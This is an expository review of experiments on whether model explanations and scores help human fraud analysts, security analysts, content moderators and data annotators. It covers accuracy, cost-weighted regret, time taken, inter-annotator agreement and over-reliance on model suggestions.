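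LIME uses only the model's inputs and scores. It makes many altered copies of the payment, records the model's score for each, and fits a weighted sum to the results, counting copies that resemble the original more heavily. If the copies covered the four combinations in the example equally and LIME counted them all equally, each warning sign would get 40 points. The weighted sum would then predict a 60% chance of fraud for this payment instead of 80%, because a sum cannot reproduce a rule that requires both signs. The copies are random, so LIME's weights can change from one run to the next. Jesus and colleagues used 5,000 copies and fixed the random seed to prevent this.

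In both studies, analysts saw the six features with the largest weights, described in plain words. Red marked features that raised the score, and green marked features that lowered it. All three methods used the same format so that differences in appearance would not affect the results.

The methods often gave different features for the same payment. Jesus and colleagues found that TreeSHAP and TreeInterpreter had 53% of their features in common, LIME and TreeSHAP 41%, and LIME and TreeInterpreter only 23.5%, or between one and two features out of six. LIME also used only 34 of the 111 available features across the experiment, and its most common feature appeared in 90% of its explanations. An analyst who sees the same feature on nearly every payment learns little from it about any one payment.

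### The first study: half the payments fraudulent

Jesus and colleagues selected 1,300 payments from the review band so that about half were fraudulent. The analysts could only approve or decline each payment. They worked first with the payment data alone, then with the score added, and finally with an explanation as well. Each condition used different payments.

| What analysts saw | Accuracy | Frauds caught | Legitimate payments declined | Time per payment | Fleiss' kappa |
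|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 62.0% | 35.9% | 15.7% | 59.5 s | 0.41 |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 25.0% | 19.6% | 44.6 s | −0.02 |
| With LIME | 58.6% | 27.0% | 10.1% | 50.3 s | 0.53 |
| With TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 25.6% | 12.7% | 43.0 s | 0.30 |
| With TreeSHAP | 59.7% | 31.1% | 12.0% | 45.7 s | 0.15 |

With the score, analysts decided 25% faster, but their accuracy fell from 62.0% to 51.0%, about the same as a coin toss. The drop had a p-value of 0.08, which counted as statistically significant because the team had set its threshold at 0.10 rather than the 0.05 most researchers use.

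Part of the drop also came from a difference in how much fraud the samples contained. The published rates imply that 92 of the 200 payments in the data-only condition were fraudulent, compared with 104 of 196 in the condition with the score. These analysts approved most payments, so extra fraud in a sample lowered their accuracy. If half the payments in each condition had been fraudulent, their accuracy would have been 60.1% without the score and 52.7% with it, a gap of seven points instead of eleven.

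Accuracy was 5.5 to 8.7 points higher with explanations than with the score alone, but none of these gains was statistically significant. Jesus and colleagues report this in their results, but in their abstract they write that all the explainers improved accuracy over the score, without that caveat. Amarasinghe and colleagues later wrote that the earlier team had found a statistically significant increase, which is wrong if they meant the comparison with the score alone. A reader who relied on the abstract or the later paper would overestimate the evidence for explanations.

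The gain could still be real. The three explanation conditions combined had an accuracy of 58.3%, about seven points higher than with the score alone, with a margin of error of about eight points. The team chose a sample size that could detect differences of 15 points, so the study could easily have missed a smaller benefit.

After each payment with an explanation, analysts rated how much the explanation had helped. TreeInterpreter got the most positive answers and was the fastest, but analysts were slightly less accurate with it than with the other two methods. LIME was the slowest, and analysts rated it worst for speed, but they agreed with each other most when using it, perhaps because its explanations kept highlighting the same few features. The kappa figures for agreement are uncertain because they come from the roughly one in eight payments that all three analysts reviewed. Jesus and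 colleagues suggest that the fall to −0.02 reflects the small number of shared payments and the high share of approvals.

### The second study: a queue closer to the real one

Amarasinghe and colleagues thought the first experiment differed from the analysts' work in ways that affected its conclusions. In their own study, they kept fraud at its real rate of 15%, let analysts escalate, and used 500 payments per condition, none of which the analysts had seen before. They also asked the same questions about confidence and information after every decision, including those made without explanations, and interviewed the analysts at the end.

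The team added two placebo explanations. One showed six features picked at random. The other showed details that could not matter, such as the seconds in the payment's timestamp or the last two digits of the customer's IP address.

Placebos are worth including because people can respond to the idea of AI help alone. *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022) tested for this by changing only what participants were told about a system. *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt* (2023) cites evidence that a sham AI can make people feel helped and can change their decisions. A fraud analyst who sees six coloured features might likewise feel better informed, whatever the features are.

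### Percent Dollar Regret

Accuracy weights every mistake equally, but a retailer loses more from a $2,000 fraud than from a $20 one, and more from approving a fraud than from declining a legitimate customer. Amarasinghe and colleagues therefore introduced Percent Dollar Regret, the share of possible revenue lost to wrong decisions.

Approving a legitimate payment of value *v* earns *v* immediately. The team assumed that the customer would later spend another λ*v*, with λ = 3, so approving the payment is worth (1 + λ)*v*, or 4*v*.

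If the analyst wrongly declines the payment, the retailer does not lose all of this, because the customer may pay another way. The team put the chance of losing the sale at β = 0.5 and the chance of losing the customer's future spending at δ = 0.1. The expected loss is (β + δλ)*v*, or 0.8*v*.

If the analyst approves a fraudulent payment, the retailer has to refund the real cardholder, loses the goods and pays a fee. It may also attract more fraud and face penalties from card processors. The team put the total cost, *c*, at three times the payment. Declining a fraudulent payment neither earns nor loses anything. The formula is then:

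Regret = [(β + δλ) × F + c × M] / [(1 + λ) × L]

F is the total value of legitimate payments that analysts declined, M is the total value of frauds they approved, and L is the total value of all legitimate payments. Escalated payments count as correct, but each adds 600 seconds to the analysts' time.

Suppose an analyst reviews 100 payments of equal value, of which 85 are legitimate and 15 are fraudulent. The analyst declines 10 legitimate payments and approves 8 fraudulent ones. The false alarms cost 10 × 0.8 = 8 and the missed frauds cost 8 × 3 = 24. The legitimate payments could have earned 85 × 4 = 340, so regret is (8 + 24) / 340, or 9.4%.

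The published formula has a sign error. Amarasinghe and colleagues call the cost of a missed fraud α, add it in the numerator as above, and then give its value as −3. With that value, regret in the example would be (8 − 24) / 340, or −4.7%, meaning the analyst's mistakes had earned the retailer more than perfect decisions would have. The figure −3 makes sense as the revenue from a missed fraud, but the formula should use the cost, +3. The reported results seem to use the right sign, because the error rates for analysts who saw the score imply a regret of about 9% with a cost of 3, and the paper reports 8.9%.

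When only 15% of payments are fraudulent, an analyst can score higher on accuracy by ignoring fraud altogether. Someone who approved all 100 payments without reading them would be right 85% of the time, more often than the analysts were in any condition of the experiment. But all 15 frauds would get through, at a cost of 45, and regret would be 45 / 340, or 13.2%, worse than in any condition.

Under the assumed costs, approving a payment is the better choice only if its chance of being fraudulent is below 0.8 / 3.8, or 21%. An analyst who declines only payments that are more likely than not to be fraudulent will have good accuracy but let too much fraud through. The team based the cost figures on data and conversations with the analysts, and reports that its findings held when it varied those figures.

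### What the score and the explanations changed

| What analysts saw | Accuracy | Frauds caught | Legitimate payments declined | Regret | Time per payment | Escalated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 76.6% | 48.6% | 18.7% | 9.5% | 79.2 s | 5.9% |
| Data and score | 82.2% | 49.3% | 12.0% | 8.9% | 51.3 s | 2.2% |
| With TreeSHAP | 81.9% | 38.4% | 10.6% | 9.7% | 67.3 s | 3.2% |
| With TreeInterpreter | 80.9% | 40.5% | 12.1% | 10.0% | 65.6 s | 2.8% |
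| With LIME | 83.2% | 38.7% | 8.0% | 11.6% | 57.7 s | 2.6% |
| With random features | 82.7% | 38.7% | 10.0% | 9.0% | 56.3 s | 1.2% |
| With irrelevant details | 81.2% | 29.9% | 9.5% | 9.7% | 62.2 s | 1.6% |

The score raised accuracy from 76.6% to 82.2% and saved almost 30 seconds per payment. Regret hardly changed, because analysts caught about the same share of frauds and improved only by declining fewer legitimate customers.

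Most of the time saved came from fewer escalations. At 600 seconds each, escalations account for about 35 of the 79 seconds per payment in the data-only condition and 13 of the 51 seconds with the score. This difference makes up about 22 of the 28 seconds saved. The analysts' own reviewing time fell only from about 44 to 38 seconds.

Adding explanations to the score did not significantly change regret, accuracy or escalations. It slowed analysts down by about 16 seconds with TreeSHAP and 14 with TreeInterpreter. Excluding the time for escalations, analysts spent about 10 seconds longer on each payment with either method than with the score alone, and 4 seconds longer with LIME.

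Placebo explanations had much the same effect as real ones. Regret was 9.0% with random features and 9.7% with irrelevant details, within the range of the other conditions. Without escalations, analysts spent about 11 seconds longer on a payment with random features, and about 14 seconds longer with irrelevant details, than with the score alone. Analysts therefore probably slowed down because they had six extra lines to read, whatever those lines contained.

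The real explanations did not improve decisions, so there was no gain for a placebo effect to explain. The placebos are more informative about how analysts felt. Analysts said they were sure of 12% of their decisions with data only, 24% with the score, and over ten percentage points more than that with real explanations. With placebos, the figure was about the same as with the score alone. Analysts also rated the quality of their information much lower with placebos than with data only, even though they had the same data plus the score.

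Analysts could tell real explanations from useless ones and were more confident with the real ones, but did not make better decisions with them. Buçinca and colleagues found a similar gap between what people thought of explanations and how well they decided with them, but their participants were lay people judging meals, not professionals doing their own job.

The study found no benefit, but with 500 payments per condition, only about 75 of them fraudulent, it could have missed a modest effect. The largest change was a drop in the share of frauds analysts caught, from 49% with the score to about 40% with each real explanation, though a difference of that size could be chance.

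### How far the results for each method can be trusted

LIME had both the highest accuracy and the highest regret. The high regret more likely came from differences in the value of the payments than from LIME encouraging analysts to approve fraud. If all payments had had the same value, the error rates in the table would imply a regret of just under 10% for LIME and about 11% for the irrelevant details, the reverse of the reported order. The analysts who saw LIME's explanations evidently made some of their mistakes on large payments.

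Martin, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations*, calculated the regret from following the model alone on each condition's payments. It was 16.4% for LIME's payments and 10.2% for TreeInterpreter's, so LIME's payments were harder for the model, and perhaps for the analysts too. Random assignment prevents deliberate bias, but with a few hundred payments of very different values, one condition can still get a harder set. Testing the same payments in every condition, with different analysts, would solve this problem but needs more than three people.

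Martin and colleagues also tested whether the explanations contained information analysts could have used. They trained machine learning models to detect fraud from the same material analysts saw, with 1,000 payments for training and 500 for testing in each condition. These simulated analysts had a regret of 9.7% with the data and score alone, 7.1% when TreeInterpreter's features were added, 8.1% with TreeSHAP's and 10.3% with LIME's. None of the differences was statistically significant.

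This result suggests that the analysts did not overlook a strong signal in the explanations. It is also expected, because these methods calculate their weights from the payment and the model, and cannot add new facts about the customer. The explanations could still help a person by pointing to the right fields. The simulation cannot rule out this kind of help, because a simulated analyst reads all 112 fields at once and does not need that guidance.

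Martin and colleagues then left out the payment data, so that the simulated analysts had only the score and six weighted features. Regret stayed about the same with TreeInterpreter, at 7.2%, but rose to 15.2% with LIME. They suggest that a good explanation might save time if it replaced the full record instead of adding to it. The fraud analysts interviewed by Amarasinghe and colleagues had proposed something similar. These analysts wanted the interface to use the explanations to direct them to the relevant information, and wanted to know how the highlighted features had related to past decisions. Neither team tested these designs with analysts.

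### Why the two studies disagree

Neither study found that explanations significantly improved decisions compared with the score alone. The results differ more on the effect of the score itself, which lowered accuracy by 11 points in the first study and raised it by almost 6 in the second. Amarasinghe and colleagues call their conclusion drastically different from the earlier one, but the two studies differ less about explanations than that suggests.

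The share of fraud explains part of the difference. Analysts in the first study were most accurate when they saw only the data, because they caught the most frauds that way and half the payments were frauds. With explanations, they caught fewer frauds but declined fewer legitimate customers. If they had made mistakes at the same rates in a queue with 15% fraud, their accuracy would have been 77% with data only and between 78% and 80% with explanations, so the paper's main result, that analysts do best without information from the model, would not hold.

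However, the score alone would still have been worst, at 72%, so the base rate does not explain why the score hurt accuracy in one study and helped in the other. Jesus and colleagues suggest that the score misled analysts because all the payments were close to the model's decision threshold, but that was largely true in the second study as well. Artificially balancing the payments may have made the score more misleading, because a score that suits a queue with 15% fraud understates the risk when half the payments are fraudulent. But this would mainly make analysts too lenient, and in the first study they also declined more legitimate customers when they saw the score. With about 200 payments in each condition and a p-value of 0.08, chance is a serious possibility.

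Both studies also used a fixed order of conditions. Analysts worked with data only, then with the score, then with explanations. In the second study, practice could therefore account for part of the improvement with the score, and getting used to a new display could account for part of the extra time with explanations. Analysts saw the TreeSHAP explanations first and the placebos last. Amarasinghe and colleagues acknowledge that analysts may have learned to ignore unhelpful explanations by then, which would make the placebos look better.

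The table shows a sign of such a drift. Analysts approved more payments in the later conditions, both fraudulent and legitimate. They approved 72% in the data-only condition, 81% with the score and about 86% in each placebo condition at the end. They may have been learning how rare fraud was in the sample, or getting tired. Either way, the differences between conditions partly reflect when each one took place in the experiment. Practice does not explain everything, though, because confidence rose with real explanations and fell again with the placebos that followed.

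Both studies are limited because they had only three analysts. Amarasinghe and colleagues used a statistical model to account for differences between the three, and the effects on time remained. That supports the conclusion for these analysts but is weak evidence about others. The team points out that no other analysts were available for this work, so a larger study would have needed a different company. The second study is still the better guide to this retailer's queue because it had the real share of fraud, the real choices and more payments, and it gives the retailer no reason to add these explanations.

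It is also more informative than studies that leave out the score-only condition. Amarasinghe and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment in which five anaesthetists predicted dangerous drops in blood oxygen during surgery. They did better with a model's prediction and an explanation than with neither, but the experiment had no condition with the prediction alone.

### Later studies with professional analysts

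The largest later experiment, *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025), tested a Microsoft AI agent that sorts emails employees have reported as possible phishing, meaning attempts to trick them into giving up passwords or money. The 167 participants were professional security analysts from outside the company, and each classified 25 emails. One group saw the emails in random order, without the agent's help. Another saw the emails that the agent judged malicious first, with its verdicts and short written reasons. A third saw the emails in the same order as the second group, but without the verdicts or reasons, and did not know that an AI had chosen the order.

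This third group lets Bono separate the value of the ranking from the value of the verdicts and reasons shown with it. Bono estimates that analysts with the agent's help would find 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute if they reviewed only the emails it flagged. About 83% of the gain came from skipping the rest of the queue and 17% from seeing the verdicts and reasons. The estimate assumes that 12% of emails are malicious and the agent makes no mistakes. If instead 20% are malicious, and the agent is right about 80% of the emails it flags and finds 80% of the malicious ones, the gain falls to 3.1 times.

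No group saw verdicts without reasons, so we can't tell how much of the 17% came from the explanations. The verdict appeared on the main screen, but the reason was in a separate text file that some analysts may never have opened.

To measure over-reliance, Bono replaced some of the agent's verdicts with wrong ones and attached plausible reasons. When the agent called a malicious email harmless, 46% of the analysts who saw its verdict missed the threat, compared with 17% of those working without it. When the agent called a harmless email malicious, the two groups made mistakes at similar rates (54% and 48%). The study therefore found that analysts relied too heavily on the agent's "harmless" verdicts, but it did not detect over-reliance on its "malicious" ones.

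Analysts who did not see the agent's verdict caught 83% of the threats in emails that the agent considered harmless. Bono concludes that analysts need not review such emails, since they would probably agree with the agent anyway. But hiding the verdict on a sample of them would let analysts catch some of the threats that the agent misses.

Rajhans (2026), in *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, varied the order of the conditions between participants, whereas the fraud studies used a fixed order. Twelve security analysts and twelve graduate students each classified 16 simulated security alerts, four with each of four displays. They were right 65% of the time when shown the AI's confidence, 71% with a written reason, and 78% with a counterfactual explanation, which describes what would have to change for the AI to decide differently. They were most accurate,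 at 82%, with a display that combined confidence with an optional written reason.

The 17-point gap between confidence alone and confidence with a reason is this study's closest measure of an incremental effect, and it is much larger than any effect in the fraud studies. However, Rajhans does not report how often the AI's recommendations were right. If they were nearly always right, any display that persuaded people to follow them would raise accuracy. Rajhans notes that novices sometimes accepted written reasons uncritically. Each display was tested on only 96 decisions, half of them by students, and Rajhans treats the results as preliminary.

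*Detection, Attribution, Narration* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system deployed at the Singapore bank OCBC for detecting money mules, people whose accounts criminals use to move stolen money. A model ranks customers by risk, TreeSHAP identifies the ten most influential features, and a language model turns them into a short written summary for a team of three analysts. An early version showed TreeSHAP's weights as a chart, but analysts found it slow to read, which fits the slowdown in the fraud study.

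After the bank introduced the system, analysts confirmed 89% of alerts as money mules, up from 61% under the old rules. The bank did not compare analysts with and without the written explanations, so the new ranking could be responsible for all of the improvement. The analysts also read the explanations before deciding whether an alert was correct, so a persuasive one could lead them to confirm an alert about an innocent customer, which would raise the confirmation rate. Zhang and colleagues report that analysts found the explanations less demanding than the charts. Evaluators rated the language models' explanations for 20 confirmed mules, and the chosen model averaged 4.2 out of 5 for factual accuracy. They did not rate any explanations for customers whom analysts had cleared, where a convincing explanation would do the most harm.

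Other recent work measures only opinions or includes no human test. *Knowledge-Integrated Representation Learning for Crypto Anomaly Detection under Extreme Label Scarcity* (2026) had 24 anti-money-laundering professionals rate two kinds of explanation for flagged transactions. They clearly preferred explanations that traced a path between accounts over lists of features, but the study did not measure their decisions. *Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows* (2026) reviewed language models that write up fraud investigations and found that their evaluations largely omit tests with people. *From Prediction to Explainable Provider Behavior Profiles for Fraud, Waste, and Abuse* (2026) describes a system that profiles healthcare providers with unusual billing, and lists a blinded comparison by several analysts as the immediate next step. The comparison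 would record how long analysts take to explain a case and whether they still have to request more data.

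## Labelling social media posts with explanations: speed and agreement

The fraud analysts took longer when they saw explanations, probably because they had six more lines to read. Content moderators also work through a queue of flagged items, but they usually judge a short text, so software can mark the explanation on the text itself. *Explainability and Hate Speech* (Calabrese, Neves and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this saves time for 25 professional moderators at Snapchat.

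### Tagged phrases and policy text

Each moderator judged whether each of 2,400 posts violated the platform's policy. For 800 posts, they saw only the post. For another 800, they also saw the policy rule that the post supposedly broke, which Calabrese and colleagues call a generic explanation. For the remaining 800, they saw a structured explanation, which highlights the phrases that break the rule and labels each one's role. In the post "immigrants are parasites", the word "immigrants" would carry the tags "target" and "protected characteristic", and "are parasites" the tag "dehumanising comparison". The generic explanation would be a sentence of policy about comparing people to insects, which would be the same for every post that broke that rule.

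Moderators averaged 18.14 seconds per post. Structured explanations cut this by 1.34 seconds, or 7.4%, with a margin of error of about 0.6 seconds. That saves about 18 minutes over 800 posts, which would otherwise take about four hours. Generic explanations made no measurable difference.

Moderators in the generic condition learned that the system had classified the post as a violation and why, so this condition was roughly like the score-only condition in the fraud studies. That information didn't make them faster, so the time saved with structured explanations probably came from the tags and not from learning the verdict.

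With structured explanations, nine moderators became significantly faster, 13 did not change and three became slower. All three had seen the structured explanations first, when they were still getting used to the material, and nearly half of the moderators said the posts differed from those they usually review. Of the 16 who saw structured explanations later, seven became faster and none became slower. The team varied the order of conditions between moderators, so practice is a much less likely explanation for the average time saving than it was in the fraud studies.

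Neither kind of explanation changed accuracy significantly, but overall accuracy was a weak test here. The reference labels came mainly from crowdsourced annotations, whereas platforms normally treat their own moderators' decisions as correct. Also, 90% of the posts violated the policy, so a moderator who always answered "violation" would have scored 90%. Without explanations, the moderators scored between 73% and 92%.

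The 80 harmless posts in each condition are a better test of over-reliance, because the explanations wrongly presented them as violations. Moderators did not make significantly more mistakes on these posts when they saw explanations. Together they made about 2,000 such judgements per condition, so a large increase would probably have shown up. But these moderators had experience with abusive posts, and new recruits or crowd workers might be easier to mislead.

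Like the headings in the GenEx experiment, most of these explanations were better than a model would have produced. Calabrese and colleagues took them from an existing dataset of human annotations and deliberately added errors, leaving 80% of the posts with a correct explanation. The best published model for producing such tags scored only about 53% on F1, a measure that combines the share of a model's answers that are right with the share of the right answers it finds. That score is from 2022 and newer models may do better, but the experiment does not show how much time their explanations would save.

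In a survey afterwards, 84% of the moderators preferred structured explanations and 8% preferred generic ones. While 60% had used the structured explanations consistently, only 8% had done so with the generic ones. Another 80% had looked at the generic explanations when in doubt, and 12% had ignored them. The moderators preferred the type of explanation they performed better with, unlike the participants in the experiment with meals by Buçinca and colleagues.

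The moderators saw little room to save more time, because they still had to read the whole post for context. They also said their doubts in everyday work mostly come from slang, unfamiliar symbols and missing cultural background, which tags do not explain. Calabrese and colleagues suggest adding written explanations for difficult posts, which they think might improve accuracy but not speed.

### Agreement on sponsored posts

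Readers often cannot tell whether an influencer who praises a lipstick on Instagram was paid to promote it. In *Closing the Loop*, Bertaglia, Huber and colleagues (2023) studied whether explanations help people identify such advertising. They could not reliably determine whether most posts were ads, so they mainly measured whether annotators agreed with each other.

The eleven volunteers were four legal experts on social media advertising, four people with some annotation experience and three with none. They labelled the captions of 200 Instagram posts as sponsored or not. Seven worked without explanations and eight with them, and both groups included the same four non-experts.

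GPT-3.5, the language model behind ChatGPT at the time, wrote the explanations, each with a list of key phrases and a short reason. In the published example, the model listed a brand's account and LTK, a platform for paid partnerships, and wrote that the post's discount code indicated a partnership. Annotators did not see the model's label, but they could easily guess it from a reason like that.

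The table gives the results from *Closing the Loop*. Krippendorff's alpha corrects agreement for chance, much as kappa does.

| Group (number of people) | Alpha | Posts on which all agreed | Disclosed ads found | Posts labelled sponsored | Majority matched GPT's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, no explanations (7) | 0.55 | 46.5% | 90.6% | 54.6% | 85.5% |
| Everyone, explanations (8) | 0.64 | 54.5% | 93.8% | 59.8% | 90.5% |
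| Legal experts, no explanations (2) | 0.52 | 76.5% | 96.9% | 57.3% | 77.5% |
| Legal experts, explanations (2) | 0.62 | 83.0% | 100% | 66.5% | 92.0% |
| Non-experts, no explanations (5) | 0.62 | 62.5% | 93.8% | 53.6% | 81.0% |
| Non-experts, explanations (6) | 0.65 | 59.5% | 93.8% | 57.6% | 88.5% |
| Did both, no explanations (4) | 0.67 | 70.0% | 96.9% | 53.1% | 78.5% |
| Did both, explanations (4) | 0.73 | 74.5% | 100% | 54.5% | 87.0% |

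Alpha rose in every group. The paper also reports that annotators labelled 9.46% more posts as sponsored. The share of posts with that label rose by 5.2 percentage points.

Only posts with a clear disclosure, such as the hashtag #ad, had a dependable reference label. Bertaglia and colleagues have very little evidence for the claim in their abstract that explanations consistently improve annotation accuracy. Every figure in the "disclosed ads" column is a multiple of 1/32, which suggests that there were 32 such posts and that the team scored one combined answer per post. If so, every rise in that column, including the one from 90.6% to 93.8%, comes from a single post. Non-experts did not improve. Disclosed ads were also the easy cases, because the caption contained the answer, and a regulator cares more about hidden advertising.

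The difference was largest among legal experts, but two people labelled without explanations and two different people labelled with them. One strict lawyer could produce that difference. Among non-experts, alpha rose slightly while the share of unanimous posts fell, perhaps because six people had to agree instead of five.

The four people who labelled the posts twice are the most informative group because their two sets of labels can be compared. Their majority label matched GPT's on 78.5% of posts without explanations and 87% with them, while the share they labelled as sponsored hardly changed. They must therefore have changed labels in both directions, mostly towards the model's answer. Bertaglia and colleagues acknowledge that this shift suggests bias towards the model, and note that labelling the same posts twice could have affected agreement.

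Moving towards the model's answer improves annotators' labels only if the model is right. The team had instructed GPT to favour "sponsored" when uncertain, to catch more hidden advertising. GPT's published scores on another set of 1,283 posts imply that it found about 90% of the sponsored posts but also called about 48% of the other posts sponsored. Annotators who followed its hints would therefore label too many posts as sponsored.

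The extra labels could still be corrections. Law students had labelled the 200 posts for an earlier project, using somewhat different definitions, and the team estimated from their labels that 65% of the posts were sponsored. The annotators with explanations came closer to that figure than those without. But two groups can label the same share of posts as sponsored without choosing the same posts, so these figures don't show whether the labels improved.

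Seven of the eight annotators felt more confident with the explanations. All eight found the highlighted words and phrases helpful, but only three found the model's reasoning helpful. The Snapchat moderators similarly preferred marked phrases to a paragraph of policy.

A follow-up with newer models gives some reason for caution about such ratings. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Legal Explanations for Regulatory Compliance in Social Media Influencer Marketing*, Gui, Bertaglia and colleagues (2025) asked two models to justify their labels under the Dutch advertising code. When the prompt included the text of the code, two legally trained assistants rated the explanations between 4.1 and 4.4 out of 5 for helpfulness, up from about 3.3, but the models' labels did not become consistently more accurate. A senior legal scholar then read four of the explanations closely and found that they seemed relevant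 and accurate at first but were chaotic, incomplete or wrong. Four cases are too few to show how common these faults are.

### Reasoning shown without the label

*ReasonScaffold* (Muthya Sudheendra and Srivastava, 2026) tried to limit the model's influence by asking annotators for their own answer first and never showing them the model's label. Annotators labelled 500 utterances from conversations, without knowing there would be a second round. They then read a language model's step-by-step reasoning about each utterance, along with examples the model had made up for each category. They were told to revise a label only if the reasoning pointed out something they had missed or clarified a borderline case. Four annotators labelled sentiment (positive, negative or neutral), and four labelled whether the utterance expressed an opinion.

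Average kappa between pairs of annotators rose from 0.76 to 0.98 for sentiment and from 0.73 to 0.85 for opinion. Yet annotators revised only 0.74% of their sentiment labels and 1.05% of their opinion labels, or about four or five labels each. Muthya Sudheendra and Srivastava conclude that the reasoning helped resolve a few ambiguous cases without causing widespread changes. They did not set out to measure accuracy, and they warn that the reasoning may have given annotators a shared bias.

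It is surprising that so few revisions could raise kappa so much. The formula for kappa can be rewritten as

κ = 1 − D / Dₑ

where D is the share of utterances on which two annotators disagree and Dₑ is the share expected by chance. For sentiment, D fell from 24% of Dₑ to 2% of it, a drop of 22%. A revision can settle at most one disagreement between two annotators. If each of them revises 0.74% of their labels, D can fall by at most 1.48 percentage points. If Dₑ stayed about the same between rounds, it was therefore no more than 1.48 / 0.22, or 6.7%. Chance disagreement is that low only if about 96% or more of the labels are the same. The same calculation for opinion gives about 90%.

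The paper does not report how common each label was. If the labels were that uneven, two annotators initially disagreed about sentiment on only about eight of the 500 utterances, and the rise in kappa comes from resolving about seven of those disagreements. If the labels were more evenly spread, the reported figures cannot all be right. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026) recommends publishing confidence intervals and analysing patterns of disagreement, which would have made this much easier to judge.

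The experiment also had no group that reviewed its labels a second time without the reasoning. Annotators made only four or five revisions each, and these may have been slips that they would have noticed anyway. Calabrese and colleagues cite earlier research in which non-professional moderators changed their minds about whether posts were toxic even with no new information. According to *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026), projects rarely check whether an annotator gives the same item the same label at different times.

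Muthya Sudheendra and Srivastava argue that the revisions do not look like anchoring, a pull towards the model's view, because they were few and went in both directions. But the model's answers also varied between utterances, so annotators who simply followed it would have revised in both directions too. The researchers compared the model's probabilities for each label with the human consensus, and could also have used them to count how many revisions moved towards the model's answer.

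They expect the extra time to be modest, though they did not measure it. Each annotator had to read reasoning about 500 utterances to change a few labels. Showing the reasoning only where annotators disagreed would take much less time, but would miss utterances that they had all labelled wrongly.

### How agreement can rise while accuracy falls

Agreement is evidence of accuracy when annotators make their mistakes independently. If two people rarely make the same mistake, a label they both choose is probably right. A misleading explanation shown to everyone removes that independence.

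Suppose three annotators label ten posts, of which five are sponsored. Without explanations, they all label six posts correctly, and on each of the other four, one person makes a mistake. Two of those four are sponsored. Explanations then clear up most of these mistakes, though one annotator still misses one sponsored post. But for three unsponsored posts, the model's explanation is that a brand name indicates a partnership, and all three annotators believe it.

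| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Posts that all three label correctly | 6 | 6 |
| Posts with one mistake | 4 | 1 |
| Posts that all three label wrongly | 0 | 3 |
| Correct labels | 26 of 30 (87%) | 20 of 30 (67%) |
| Labels that say "sponsored" | 15 of 30 | 23 of 30 |
| Fleiss' kappa | 0.47 | 0.81 |
| Posts correct after a majority vote | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

With explanations, the share of agreeing pairs rises from 0.733 to 0.933. The agreement expected by chance also rises, from 0.5 to 0.642, because "sponsored" becomes the more common label. A project manager looking only at kappa would think the labels had improved a great deal.

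The explanations do more harm here once the labels are combined by majority vote. Many projects collect several labels per item and keep the most common one, which works well when annotators make mistakes on different items. Without explanations, the vote corrects all four mistakes. With explanations, it keeps the wrong label on the three posts that everyone got wrong, and nothing in the finished dataset shows that those labels are doubtful.

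*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports that suggested labels strongly influenced annotators' choices in a preregistered experiment with 410 crowd workers. The workers identified themes in excerpts from community conversations, mainly about vaccination in New York, with five people labelling each excerpt. Some of them saw labels suggested by GPT-4. Without suggestions, all five people chose 8% of the labels that GPT-4 would have suggested. When the software highlighted those labels in advance, all five chose 38% of them. Workers who saw suggestions felt more confident but were no faster.

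Evaluating GPT-4 against labels made with its suggestions also made it look better than it was. Its average F1 was 0.47 against the majority labels of people who had worked without help and 0.79 against those of people who had seen its suggestions as text, although its own labels were the same. The suggestions could change a social scientist's conclusions too. A majority found the theme of basing vaccine decisions on data in four excerpts without the suggestions and in 19 with them. Schroeder and colleagues conclude that giving several annotators the same suggestions inherently raises their agreement.

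Those studies tested suggested labels, and an explanation without a label may have a weaker effect. But the four people who labelled sponsored posts twice saw only the model's key phrases and reasons, and their answers also moved towards the model's.

### Agreement with a written policy

Some projects have good reasons to want agreement for its own sake. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes descriptive annotation, which records what different people believe, from prescriptive annotation, which asks everyone to apply one set of rules. A social media company needs prescriptive labels because it has to make one decision about each post and treat similar posts alike. People who reasonably disagree about what is hateful can still be right or wrong about what the company's policy says. Calabrese and colleagues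 take this view of moderation.

For such a project, an explanation that makes annotators more consistent could be useful even if there is no deeper truth to discover. But annotators also have to follow the policy, and kappa measures only their agreement with each other. The sponsored-post annotators had written rules too, and the study could not show whether they applied those rules better with GPT's help.

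Detailed guidelines can produce high agreement without a model. Röttger and colleagues had three groups of 20 people label the same 200 Twitter posts. Kappa was 0.20 among people who gave their personal view of whether each post was hateful, 0.15 among those who received only a short definition of hate speech, and 0.78 among those who received detailed guidelines. Anyone can read guidelines and object to them, whereas a model may apply a rule that nobody has written down.

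Disagreement is also useful in a prescriptive project, because it shows where annotators have misunderstood the guidelines or where the guidelines are unclear. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) gives an example from HateXplain, a set of posts that annotators had labelled as hateful, offensive or normal, where 42.6% of the disagreements were about whether a post was hateful or offensive. A policy team could use that result to clarify the boundary between the two labels. If every annotator had seen the same explanation first, the team might not have learned that the boundary was unclear.

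In descriptive projects, disagreement is part of what researchers want to measure. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) cites a study in which annotators judged whether one sentence follows from another. Disagreement persisted as researchers collected more ratings, so noise alone could not explain it. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) cites evidence that people's demographics, experiences and beliefs significantly affect what they label as hate speech. An explanation that led every annotator to the same label would remove these differences from the data.

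A model's reasoning may not represent human annotators well either. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2026) reports that the kind of reasoning models learn from tasks with checkable answers made them worse at predicting how people would disagree, although simple step-by-step prompting helped some other models.

The two rounds in ReasonScaffold offer a practical way to keep this information. Annotators record their own labels before they see any reasoning, so a project can save the labels from both rounds. It can then use the second set where it needs one consistent answer and the first to see where people originally disagreed.

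## Re-checking the labels ranked as most likely wrong

Disagreement between annotators can point to doubtful labels only if several people have labelled each item. Many large datasets have one label per item and are too big to check in full. A project can instead train a model on the data and ask people to check the labels that conflict with its predictions first. These labels are ranked like the cases in the fraud queue, but by how likely each label is to be wrong.

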